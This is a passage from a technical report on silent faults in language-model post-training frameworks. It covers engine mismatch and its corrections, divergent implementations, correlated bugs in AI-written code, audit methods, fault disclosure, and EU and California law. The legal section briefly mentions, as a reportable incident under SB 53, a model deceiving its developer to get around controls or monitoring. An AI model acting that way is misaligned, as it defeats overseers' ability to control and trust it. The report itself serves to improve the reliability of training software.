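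| Model and method | Measured on | With vLLM | With VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | Training problems | 0.574, then down to 0.255 | Up to 0.753 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE | AIME 2024 problems | 0.293, then down to 0.067 | Up to 0.534 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, probabilities recomputed | Training problems | 0.87, then down to almost 0 | About 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, probabilities passed on | Training problems | Down to about 0.4 | About 0.93 |

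(REINFORCE is a simpler method that makes one update from each batch of rollouts.)

The two GRPO rows differ in where the software gets the probability that each token had when the model generated it. If the software recomputes that probability in the training engine, it compares the training engine only with itself and does not detect the mismatch between the two engines. Taking the probability from the generating engine is the right starting point, but the update still improves probabilities as the training engine calculates them, and some of that improvement is lost when the weights go back to the generating engine. In the first ten steps of one run, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, compared with none with VeXact.

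The problem was hard to spot early in the usual logs. When the training engine recomputed the probabilities, the KL estimates stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. Developers would still notice a collapse this large, but a milder mismatch might make a model only somewhat worse and go unnoticed.

The collapse also occurred with other random seeds and with a small Llama model. However, all the experiments used mathematics, and the runs in the table did not correct for the mismatch, an option several frameworks now offer.

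### Four remedies for the mismatch

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by a weight:

weight = min( training engine's probability ÷ generating engine's probability, limit )

If the training engine gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the generating engine gave it 0.2, the token counts 1.5 times, to make up for the generating engine producing it less often than the training engine would have. A limit of 2 keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the update, so a token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 would count twice instead of ten times. The team's workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that this limited weighting keeps training stable even when the generating engine uses less precise numbers to save time.

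Different teams develop verl, slime, OpenRLHF, SkyRL and OAT, but all five had to add the correction. Rerunning a task from one framework in another would therefore probably have reproduced the problem.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group found larger mismatches in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, or "experts". A tiny numerical difference can make the two engines choose different experts. Zhao and colleagues argue that importance sampling may eventually stop improving such models, and they offer their own correction, IcePop, which they say the developers of GLM-5 and ERNIE-4.5-VL have used. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has its own framework and presumably met the same problem. So a company that writes its own training software can still share a fault with its rivals if it uses the same model design.

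DeepSeek's team took several smaller measures, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes:

- Keep Routing records which experts the generating engine chose and makes the training engine use the same ones. DeepSeek calls this crucial for stability.
- Keep Sampling Mask deals with a common setting that stops the generating engine from choosing very unlikely tokens. The training engine would otherwise treat those tokens as possible, so the software saves the list of excluded tokens and applies it in training too.
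- Off-policy sequence masking drops a response with a below-average reward if the current policy has become much less likely to write it than the generating engine was.

The most direct remedy is to make the engines produce identical results. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams checked every operation that a 1.7-billion-parameter model uses to compute its probabilities. They imported vLLM's versions into TorchTitan and wrote matching gradient code. The model reached a higher reward in fewer steps, but the run was 2.4 times slower.

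Correcting for mismatch afterward may be good enough. In the VeXact experiments, the best combination of corrections weighted individual tokens by truncated importance sampling and rejected whole responses whose total mismatch was too large. Its results came close to those of exact agreement. But rejecting responses discards some useful data, and without VeXact's results to aim for, the researchers would have had to set the thresholds largely by trial and error.

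### When implementations disagree

Separate programs share some faults, but they also differ in ways their users do not expect. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 video games. Three beat human performance in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15 per cent. Even the best three differed significantly from one another on nine games.

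Hundal and colleagues traced the gaps mainly to details in the code. In a pilot study of another algorithm, for instance, one library began reducing the agent's random exploration immediately, while another did so much later. Neither choice is obviously a bug, but a paper that names only the algorithm would not reveal the difference.

The choice of implementation can also reverse a scientific result. When the researchers repeated an earlier study with different code for the same algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested were reversed. They found 23 papers that treated implementations as interchangeable.

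These agents played games and the libraries were not language-model frameworks, so the exact figures do not carry over. The study still shows that comparing implementations will often reveal disagreements. Explaining a disagreement is harder than finding it, because it may come from a fault, a reasonable choice or chance. Training is random, so Hundal and colleagues needed many runs to separate real differences from chance, and they used about 10,000 GPU hours. A similar study with large language models would need far more computing time.

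### Code written by the same AI models

AI coding models have made it easy to write many versions of the same program. The independence of those versions is doubtful, because a few companies' models write them all and were probably trained on much of the same public code.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents using five coding tools and 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

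One mistake caused most of the failures. The specification in effect requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

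Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three, and Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the approach is useful. However, one very bad program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, which is also the number of joint failures within each of the three languages, so voting evidently did not correct the shared mistake.

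*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a broader experiment, which tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Five programs voting on the answer solved 91 per cent of the problems, compared with 88 per cent for a single program. This gain was 44 per cent of what independent failures would have given, and the share fell below 30 per cent when one model wrote all the versions. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

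*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) offers some evidence for independence. It classified 86,726 faulty programs written by seven models and found that the kinds of error varied strongly between models and programming languages. But these programs had failed to compile or had crashed, so the finding is only weak evidence about silent errors, which matter more in training code.

None of these experiments used training software. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but that would not make the remaining mistakes independent, since they would tend to be in the hard cases. If two teams ask the same model to write a GRPO loss, they may both get the version most common in public code, along with any flaw it has.

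### What a second implementation is worth

Ethereum is a blockchain whose operators vote on each new block of transactions. To contain faults, its community urges operators to spread across several independently written programs, called clients. A block becomes final only with two thirds of the votes, so a fault in a client with less than a third of them cannot stop the network by itself. In December 2025, a fault in the client Prysm took many of its operators offline, but the network kept running because the other clients did not share the fault.

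There is no such vote in training, because a developer normally trains a model with one framework, and a rival's correct model does not repair a faulty one. If developers used more frameworks, a single fault would reach fewer models, and the largest developers' preference for their own software already provides some of that protection. Using more frameworks would not prevent faults that come from a shared package, a published formula or a common design.

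To detect faults, a developer can train with one framework and use a second implementation only as a check. Knight and Leveson describe two safety systems that work in a similar way. In the Airbus A310's flap controls, two programs disconnect the system if they disagree, and in Swedish railway signalling, a pair of programs turns the lights red. This works wherever stopping is safe, and stopping a training run usually only delays it.

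Bishop's arithmetic favours two versions that stop when they disagree over three versions that vote. If each version has a 50 per cent chance of being free of faults, three versions have a 50 per cent chance of containing a fault-free majority. Two versions that stop when they disagree have a 75 per cent chance of being safe, because they are dangerous only if both are faulty. If each version has a 90 per cent chance of being fault-free, the figures rise to 97 and 99 per cent. These calculations assume that faults occur independently, so shared mistakes would lower the figures.

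Comparing versions reveals more faults when someone investigates every disagreement. Engineers did this in a repeat of the reactor project and found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as found only when a majority of versions outvoted the faulty one, and their totals were 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the stricter counting rule partly explains the lower figures. For training code, agreement among most frameworks should not settle a dispute, because the majority can be wrong, as it was when most of them had the averaging fault.

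A second production framework takes a lot of work to maintain, because its developers must add every new method and support every new model. A checking program can be much smaller, because it does not have to be fast or handle the largest models. VeXact, for example, has about as much code as a deliberately minimal version of vLLM. A slow check can also be run on only some of the training steps. If it took 2.4 times as long as normal training but repeated only one step in 100, it would add about 2.4 per cent to the computing time.

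Checking single training steps also avoids much of the randomness that made Hundal and colleagues' comparison so expensive. Given the same weights, rollouts and rewards, two correct programs should produce nearly the same loss and gradient. Comparison with a simple program that does no offloading would have exposed the DeepSpeed fault in one update, provided the framework under test used the settings that triggered it.

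A small checking program therefore probably gives most of the detection benefit of a second framework with much less upkeep, although nobody has measured this for post-training software. If its author copies the framework's loss function or works from the same flawed formula, both programs will have the same error and the check will miss it. Using an AI model to write the checking program saves money but carries the same risk, especially if that model also helped write the framework. A developer could lower the risk by using a different company's model and giving it the objective but not the existing code.

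## Auditing shared training code

A small checking program is one of several ways to find a silent fault before it reaches a model. Checks can take anywhere from seconds on a laptop to days on many GPUs, but all of them need a correct answer to compare with the code's result. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that a universal test for silent bugs is infeasible, because the correct result depends on the function, how a program calls it, and the data. Testers have to find the correct answer case by case, from a hand calculation, exact mathematics, a second setting that should give the same result, or another program.

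### Known answers and exact gradients

The easiest test compares a function's output on a simple input with an answer worked out by hand. In the dose example, this test would catch a framework that raised negative rewards to zero, because its advantages would differ from the hand-calculated ones. A similar test would train a toy model for one step and check that the response with the higher reward had become more likely. This would have caught the reversed reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment.

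Loss masking, which selects the tokens a model is trained to predict, needs to be tested on real data. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before its teams rely on it. One check runs every example through the framework's data code and compares the result with the model developer's official format. For GLM-5.3-Flash, this check revealed that the loss left out the token that ends a reply. Training therefore never taught the model to stop, even though the loss fell as usual.

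Tests of reward code need to include answers that are hard to grade. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) lists seven kinds of answer that can cause a mathematics checker to fail. TRL's checker was vulnerable to six of them and verl's to five, though to one of those five only partly. TRL's checker took the first answer in a response and verl's took the last, so a model that corrected itself could lose its reward in TRL but not in verl. Both checkers had trouble with sets of answers that can appear in any order. Each of the seven kinds could become a permanent test.

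Such a test misses any error that its expected answer shares. If the tester had taken that answer from the original GRPO formula, the test would have missed the length bias.

An exact gradient check avoids some of this danger because it starts from the objective. The tester builds a model so small that a program can list every possible response, then changes a weight slightly and measures how the objective changes. In the two-answer example, with the policy at 0.5 and the reference at 0.99, raising θ by 0.01 lowers the KL divergence from 1.6145 to 1.6030, a slope of −1.15. The tester then averages the framework's gradient over both answers, weighted by their probabilities. With K3 in the loss, the result is −0.49 instead of −1.15, so the tester can detect the error without any training.

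A test on a model with one-token answers would still miss the other error in token-level KL losses, which is that they ignore how early tokens affect later ones. Two-token answers would be enough to show it. Tests on models of this kind would not have caught the DeepSpeed fault unless they also ran DeepSpeed's offloading code.

### Settings that should make no difference

To test gradient accumulation, a developer can process the same examples as one large batch and as several micro-batches. The loss and gradient should match, apart from rounding. This test would have caught the averaging error if the responses differed in length. It would also have caught the DeepSpeed fault if the tester had turned on offloading and used at least three micro-batches. It would miss the K3 error, which is the same no matter how the software divides the batch.

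Saving and resuming a training run should not change its results. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser for GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count when a run resumed with its data in CPU memory. The loss then differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7 per cent, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02 per cent.

Comparing the results of the same code on a CPU and a GPU is a weaker check, since the same error in the code may affect both. Wen and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning libraries in which this check missed 30 of 31 silent bugs.

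### Comparing the two engines

Before the first weight update in reinforcement learning, the policy being trained is the same model that generated the rollouts, so the ratio between its current and earlier probabilities should be 1 for every token.

verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, part of the manual for a framework in the verl family that trains image generators, describes a run in which the average ratio was 0.99996. That looks harmless, but the limit on the ratio was already cutting off about 12 per cent of the values. The software had calculated probabilities at high precision and then stored the unfinished images at low precision. Fixing this lowered the share to about 9 per cent. The manual attributes the remaining mismatch to differences between the two engines' routines.

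The same check exposed a fault in how the generating engine numbered word positions in a prompt. The standard version of that engine still had the fault when verl-omni's developers updated the page in June 2026.

A check for mismatch between the training and generating engines should record the largest difference in token probability as well as the average, because a small average can hide large differences on individual tokens. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the average difference was small in every batch, but the largest came close to the maximum of 1. In one response, the generating engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine's first choice was a colon and a line break.

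Comparing engines would not reveal a reward fault, such as a checker that rejects right answers. A run that passes the comparison at the first step can also fail it later. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch depends on how the model changes during training, and uses a sudden rise in response length as an early warning. The framework ms-swift can log several measures of mismatch throughout a run. According to Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, it does so only if users switch on either the logging or the correction, and the correction is off by default.

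### Whole runs and second frameworks

Maintainers can also train a small model after each release and compare the run with one from the previous release. This would have caught the crash in verl's `k3+` option, if the run had used that option. It would also have caught another fault on verl-omni's list, where the code added random noise at different stages for different rollouts of the same prompt. Two equally good rollouts could then get different scores, and GRPO trained on the difference. The faulty run collapsed after 28 steps, while a corrected one was still improving after 181.

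A short run can miss faults that take longer to show up in the loss. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reproduced a bug in Megatron-LM, the training engine used by slime and many others. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3 per cent from a correct run's. The paper's tool exposed the bug in 54 seconds by comparing the values inside one training step with those from a simple single-GPU version. It also detected ten other known bugs and three new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed.

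Comparing a release with the previous one finds only what has changed. If a framework's first version of GRPO used K3 in the loss and later releases kept it, these comparisons would miss it.

The most compute-intensive check is to repeat a whole training run in another framework, as Limozin and colleagues did to confirm the DeepSpeed fault. The settings of the two runs have to match closely. Limozin and colleagues used a single machine for the comparison because the number of machines affects the logged gradient norm.

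*Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) compared PyTorch with an independent framework called numbat by using each to fine-tune a small Qwen model on 168,574 clinical questions and answers. Over 42 paired tests, the loss on unseen examples differed by 0.134 per cent on average. With agreement this close, even a small gap can be worth investigating. But two frameworks could agree just as closely if both contained GRPO's length bias.

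### What current tests find

*torchtest2* (2026), which presents quick checks for PyTorch models, cites surveys that found few practical, automated tests of individual components in machine learning. Some projects test more broadly. Wen and colleagues report that Megatron-LM's developers compare short and resumed runs with stored reference runs. The rules for Megatron-Bridge, which converts models for Megatron, require a resumed run to stay within 1 per cent of an uninterrupted one.

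Past faults reveal gaps in the frameworks' own tests. No automated test can have trained a model with verl's `k3+` option, because it would have exposed the crash. Any test that split responses of unequal length into micro-batches would have caught OpenRLHF's averaging error. TRL's tests could have caught the DeepSpeed fault only by combining the three settings that triggered it. The tests that verl's and DeepSpeed's developers added with their fixes should stop those faults from returning but may not catch new ones.

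Amazon's results show that the problems an audit finds depend heavily on the kind of test. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues checked five models on three frameworks, including Miles, and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The table shows which part of the process first detected each problem.

| Method | Problems found first | Silent problems among them |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of data, loading, saving and optimiser updates | 26 | 23 |
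| One training step compared with a reference | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code | 4 | 2 |
| Whole training runs | 21 | 1 |

Whole runs were good for finding crashes, hangs and instability but poor for finding silent faults. At least 16 of the 32 silent faults occurred in runs that passed. In one case, the software loaded part of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with its rows and columns swapped. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell steadily, and the whole-run check tested only for stability.

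These checks cover supervised training, so they say nothing about reward code or KL penalties, even in Miles, which teams use for reinforcement learning.

TrainCheck, a tool from the University of Michigan, looks for silent errors during training. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool infers rules that should hold throughout training and reports when a run breaks one. The University of Michigan (2025) reported that TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one step, compared with two for existing methods, and found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries. However, it learns the rules from runs that people believe are correct, so a fault present in all of those runs could become part of a rule.

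### Detecting failures in reinforcement learning runs

In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested automatic fault detection on training runs they had deliberately damaged. They trained a model on arithmetic-style problems in OpenRLHF and injected 16 types of fault, which affected rewards, generated responses, weight updates, how credit was assigned to individual steps, and tool use. Of the 779 runs, 320 had obvious faults, 448 had subtle ones and 11 were healthy.

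The detector learns how measures such as reward, KL divergence and response length develop in healthy runs, then flags runs that depart from the pattern. It flagged 79 per cent of the runs with obvious faults and 59 per cent of those with subtle ones. Identifying the type of fault was harder, and the detector scored 86 for obvious faults and 42 for subtle ones on a scale where 100 means no missed or mistaken identifications. An AI agent then tried to repair some runs by changing their settings. It reduced the severity in 46 per cent of cases, but the median case became slightly worse.

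The published rates imply that the detector also flagged one of the 11 healthy runs. At those rates, a team with 100 runs, five of which had subtle faults, would get about three correct alarms and nine false ones. Eleven healthy runs are too few to establish the true false-alarm rate.

The experiment also left out the faults that are hardest to see, because the researchers kept a damaged run only if the expected symptom appeared in its records. A detector that learns what is normal from a framework's own runs would also treat a long-standing fault as normal. For example, it would miss GRPO's length bias if every healthy run had it. This method is therefore better suited to finding runs that have gone visibly wrong than to auditing the code behind runs that look healthy.

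### Who would do the work

Maintainers are best placed to add permanent tests, since they know the code and review every change. But they may share the misunderstanding that caused a fault, so some of the tests' expected answers should come from outside the project.

Large users of shared training code have the money to audit it and a direct interest in doing so. Amazon found 61 problems, of which 42 had been fixed in the original projects or reported to them. Amazon was the first to raise eight of these. Other people had already raised the remaining 34, but the tested versions still contained them. Amazon plans to release its system as open source, which would let smaller teams repeat the checks. However, a company tends to focus on the models and settings it uses, and it has no duty to publish what it finds.

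Some of the most useful auditing has depended on academic projects. Limozin's work exposing the DeepSpeed fault was part of a master's thesis and used computing time from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Companies cannot rely on such projects to keep checking the software they share, because students graduate and grants end.

A foundation could pay for the work to continue. After Heartbleed, large technology companies funded full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of its code through the Linux Foundation's Core Infrastructure Initiative. An audit of training software would need different expertise, because security auditors look mainly for ways to break in and could miss an incorrect KL gradient.

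Outside evaluators would be most useful for private frameworks. They could supply small batches with known answers and ask the company to return the losses and gradients, without needing to see its code. The company would have to show that it had run the tests on the same version it used for training.

### Noise, cost and coverage

One objection is that training is too noisy for small errors to show. Wen and colleagues cite research in which identical runs with fixed random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points, while correcting the averaging error changed scores by less than a point. Small tests add more noise. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500.

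Comparing single steps avoids most of this noise. Wen and colleagues measured how much a gradient varies between repeated runs and between levels of precision, then set the limit at four times the larger figure. In the cases they examined, runs with no known fault stayed at or below 3.44 times that figure, and steps that failed because of a known fault reached at least 4.35 times. The margin is narrow, so the check could still miss a weaker fault.

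Computing time is a more serious objection when an audit requires full training runs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* that one reinforcement learning step with DeepSeek-V3.2 occupied 512 of Huawei's AI processors for about 50 minutes. They made a smaller model by keeping 16 of the 256 experts in each layer, which cut the processor time per step by a factor of 33. In tests on a different model with two injected faults, a version reduced in the same way showed the same symptoms as the original. One of those faults stopped learning altogether, so the tests provide little evidence about subtler faults.

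Leaving faults in place also takes up engineers' time. On one production platform that Wen and colleagues cite, engineers needed an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose a training failure that users had escalated to them.

The hardest objection to answer is that an audit covers one version and a limited set of configurations, while users change both. In Amazon's study, 27 of the 61 problems were in packages that the frameworks depend on, so updating one of those packages could make an audit out of date even if the framework stayed the same. Amazon's single-step check mostly changes one setting at a time, but the DeepSpeed fault occurred only when three settings were combined.

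Quick checks can cover many more combinations of settings. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 possible combinations. Testing them all would take about 15 hours on one machine at 54 seconds each, the time TTrace needed for its example. Real frameworks have far more settings, many with more than two values, so maintainers would have to choose which combinations to test. Users with an unusual configuration could run the same single-step check before starting a long run and again whenever they upgrade.

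## Disclosing training faults

An audit protects other users only if they learn what it found. Once someone finds a silent fault, maintainers have to correct the code and announce the change, and projects that use the code have to warn their own users. Model developers then have to identify which of their models the fault affected, and correct or retrain them. DeepSpeed's maintainers accepted Limozin's correction, but there is little sign that anyone completed the later steps.

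### What users heard about the two faults

DeepSpeed's notes for version 0.19.0 list 28 changes in one line each. Limozin's correction is ninth, with no advice about models already trained. Judging by their titles, at least five other changes fix faults that could also have altered trained models. They include the two other accumulation faults, an error in setting up a learning-rate schedule, and a "topkgating major bug", which concerns how mixture-of-experts models route inputs to experts.

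Limozin described the code change in DeepSpeed more clearly, explaining that the software had "effectively dropped" gradients. But users had to open the change to read that description.

OpenRLHF's users had even less information. The news list on its project page mentions neither fault. It announces two forks from 2025, LMM-R1 and MARTI, which probably copied the averaging fault, and their maintainers would need to know about any correction. The page also gives DeepSpeed 0.18.2 as the minimum version for one optimiser, so a user could meet that requirement and still have the DeepSpeed fault.

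OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, part of its manual, advises anyone who needs certain discontinued features to install an older release. The advice is reasonable, but those releases probably contain the averaging fault, which the note does not mention.

Developers can give users enough information in one line of a release note to decide whether to investigate a fault. In April 2026, SkyRL's developers listed a correction under the labels "bug" and "algorithm" and named the setting that exposed users to the fault. The old code had wrapped a KL calculation in a command that stops PyTorch from computing gradients. If the command covered the whole calculation, anyone who had switched on the KL loss was training without a working penalty.

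The fullest public warning of the DeepSpeed fault was the research paper by Limozin and colleagues, which named the affected settings and frameworks and listed seven more training methods whose fine-tuned baselines might be worth checking. Researchers who work on those methods will probably see the paper, but a company that fine-tunes a customer-service assistant probably won't.

### Whether anyone corrected the papers and models

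The project page for LUFFY (2025) reports an average of 44.1 on six mathematics tests for fine-tuning alone, 48.2 for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and 50.1 for LUFFY. When Limozin and colleagues ran the first two methods with correct software, both scored above 50.1, so a correction would move LUFFY from first to last.

Limozin and colleagues reported the faults in April 2026. A month later, the proceedings page for *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (LUFFY; Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had no correction notice at the top. In June, Hugging Face still listed the two fine-tuned baseline models as last updated in May 2025. Adding a warning to a model's page would normally have changed that date. A later version of the paper may contain a correction. The team has revised the paper before, rescoring every model with a more accurate checker in May 2025.

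Repeating the fine-tuning would cost roughly $400 to $600, based on the project page's figure of 24 hours on eight GPUs and a rental price of two or three dollars per GPU-hour. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning took 130 hours on the same number of GPUs. A fault in the first stage can therefore cost several times as much to fix once a developer has built later stages on it.

The uncorrected models probably do little harm, since Hugging Face showed 12 recent downloads for one and five for the other. The published comparison matters more because other teams relied on it.

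### Why security channels fit badly

Security faults have a well-developed warning system. A fault gets an identifier under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, public databases record which versions are affected, and tools such as GitHub's Dependabot alert projects that use an affected version. ShadowMQ qualified for this system because an attacker could exploit it.

The CVE programme's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A wrong gradient damages the result, but usually nobody exploits it. The usual severity score also depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw and what access the attack requires, and neither can be specified for an averaging error. If an attacker had planted the same wrong line, it would probably qualify as a vulnerability, as the xz backdoor did, even though its effect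 on the models would be identical.

Broadening the definition would also send the alerts to the wrong people. A security team can install an update, but it usually can't judge whether a model needs retraining.

Without a formal channel, people report faults wherever they can. *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a post on vLLM's public forum, came from a team whose automated tests showed worse rewards after an upgrade. The team suspected a change in how vLLM samples tokens and asked for ideas. Other teams that train with vLLM would have benefited from this information, but only if they came across the post.

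Maintainers could disclose a fault by "yanking" the affected releases on PyPI, which marks them as ones to avoid and can include a reason. The standard installer then skips a yanked release unless a user has pinned that exact version, in which case it displays a warning. That warning would reach the teams most likely to keep an old fault. But DeepSpeed's maintainers would have had to yank about 18 months of releases over a problem that affected only some users.

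A warning at the start of training would be more precise. TRL or OpenRLHF could check the installed version of DeepSpeed, look for the settings that trigger the fault, and warn only exposed users. Teams that never update their framework would not see the warning.

### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Some researchers want a reporting system for AI that covers more than security flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside researchers report flaws on a standard form, that developers run disclosure programmes with legal protection for people who report in good faith, and that a coordination centre pass reports to every company that might be affected. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) earlier proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which includes an independent panel to settle disputes over whether something is a flaw.

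Both proposals are mainly about AI models and systems, not the software that trains them. Under Longpre and colleagues' scheme, a person normally reports behavior they have seen in a finished system to the company that provides it. A warning about a training fault must go in the opposite direction, from a framework's maintainers to model developers they may not know.

The coordination centre could still help with training faults. It could pass on a warning from a framework's maintainers as easily as a report of a harmful answer, and it could connect reports about different models. If users complained that a medical assistant, a legal search tool and a coding helper had all begun answering with guesses instead of "I don't know", the centre could ask the three developers which training software they used.

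### Records that would identify exposed models

A warning is useful only to developers who know how they trained their models. LUFFY's project page shows that even a good record can be incomplete. It gives the full command for the fine-tuned baseline, including a batch size of 64 split across eight GPUs, each processing one example at a time. That makes eight micro-batches per update, so the command meets every condition for the DeepSpeed fault. But the instructions have users download whatever version of OpenRLHF is current and don't specify a version of DeepSpeed, so an investigator has to infer the version from the date.

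A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. Ordinary software bills of materials omit training frameworks because a framework is used to make the model but isn't part of it. A useful list for a model would include the training software, any local changes to it, and the settings of each training run. After a warning about a fault, a developer could search these records in minutes.

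The two main formats can hold most of this information:

| Information | SPDX (version 3.0 onwards) | CycloneDX (version 1.5 onwards) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and version | A link from the training run to each tool it used | A description of how the model was made |
| Fork or copied code | "Descendant of" and "copied to" links | A component's ancestors and the patches applied to it |
| Training settings | Lists of hyperparameters and build settings | Free-form properties |
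| Parent model | "Descendant of" link | The model's ancestors |

Neither format requires developers to fill in these fields for a training run, and neither standardizes the names of the settings. The offloading option is `adam_offload` in OpenRLHF and `offload_optimizer` in DeepSpeed. A search for one name would miss records that use the other unless the developers of these tools agreed on common names.

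Some teams already keep similar records for their own use. In a book about reinforcement learning runs on a few GPUs, Verma ties each reported number to a "run manifest", a record that readers can compare line by line with the manifest from another run.

Searching the settings can still miss affected runs. One of the other faults repaired in DeepSpeed 0.19.0 occurred when the accumulation setting was 1 and the user's own program did the accumulating. A developer searching for runs with a setting above 1 would have wrongly cleared those runs. In the contributor's test, a direct comparison easily exposed the fault because the faulty weights differed from the correct ones by about twice the learning rate after a short run.

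### What the law requires

None of three prominent laws obliges a developer to report a training fault merely because it changed a model.

| Law | Relevant duty | Would an accidental training fault trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document the training process | The duty applies with or without a fault, and may require a correction |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents involving the most capable models | Only if the fault led to serious harm |
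| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Only if the fault led to one |

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 and Annex XI require providers to document the training process, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A provider whose KL penalty had never worked might have a false description on file. Providers must keep the documentation up to date, so they should presumably correct it once they learn of the fault.

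Annex XI of the EU AI Act does not require providers to name the training framework or its version. Annex XII, which covers information for companies that build on a model, requires software versions only for software related to using the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation if they publish the weights and certain other details, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Many companies that fine-tune someone else's model also avoid these duties, because the European Commission's guidelines generally treat them as providers only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training computation.

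Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A training fault could count if it caused a fatal dosing error, but not if it only lowered a test score.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. These duties do not cover a bug that accidentally produces wrong gradients. Open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards".

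From December 2027, the same law will require manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials covering at least a product's top-level dependencies. A framework used only to train the product's model would probably be left out. Manufacturers will also have to notify a component's maintainers when they find a vulnerability in it. Amazon's audit found 34 problems in the versions it tested that other people had already raised. A similar duty to report training faults would have helped with these only if the maintainers had then acted.

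SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. A training fault could cause such deception, but the developer would have to report the deception and not the fault. The exposed reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed would not have met this definition by itself.

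SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that learned a fault had invalidated a published safety claim would risk violating the law by repeating the claim.

The three developers whose framework turned negative rewards into zeros would probably not have to report the fault under any of these laws unless someone was seriously harmed.

### What disclosure costs

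Companies treat their training methods as trade secrets, and a full list of settings could reveal much about those methods. This is a stronger objection to publishing a list for every model than to keeping one, because a developer can use a private list to check whether a fault could have affected its models. A framework's maintainers can also describe a fault without knowing who uses the code.

Reputational harm is harder to avoid. The first company to admit that a shared fault weakened its model may look worse than rivals that have the same fault and keep quiet. Researchers face a similar problem, since a corrected baseline can remove a paper's main result. A notice from the framework's maintainers would help a little by presenting the fault as a shared problem before any one user had to admit to it.

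People would soon stop reading warnings if they got too many. If six changes in a single DeepSpeed release could have altered trained models, a team that relies on dozens of packages might get several warnings a week. Maintainers could limit formal notices to silent faults that affect the data, loss, gradient or reward. They could also list the affected settings in a form that software can check, so that most users would never see a warning about an option they had not used.

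A warning about the framework's code usually gives attackers little, since the correction is already public. A warning about a particular model is riskier. If a company announced that a fault had weakened a model's refusals, attackers would know which model to try. The company could reasonably retrain the model or add other safeguards before naming it, just as security researchers often delay publication until a fix is ready. The warning about the framework's code should not have to wait, because other developers may be starting new runs with the same code.

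### A minimal advisory

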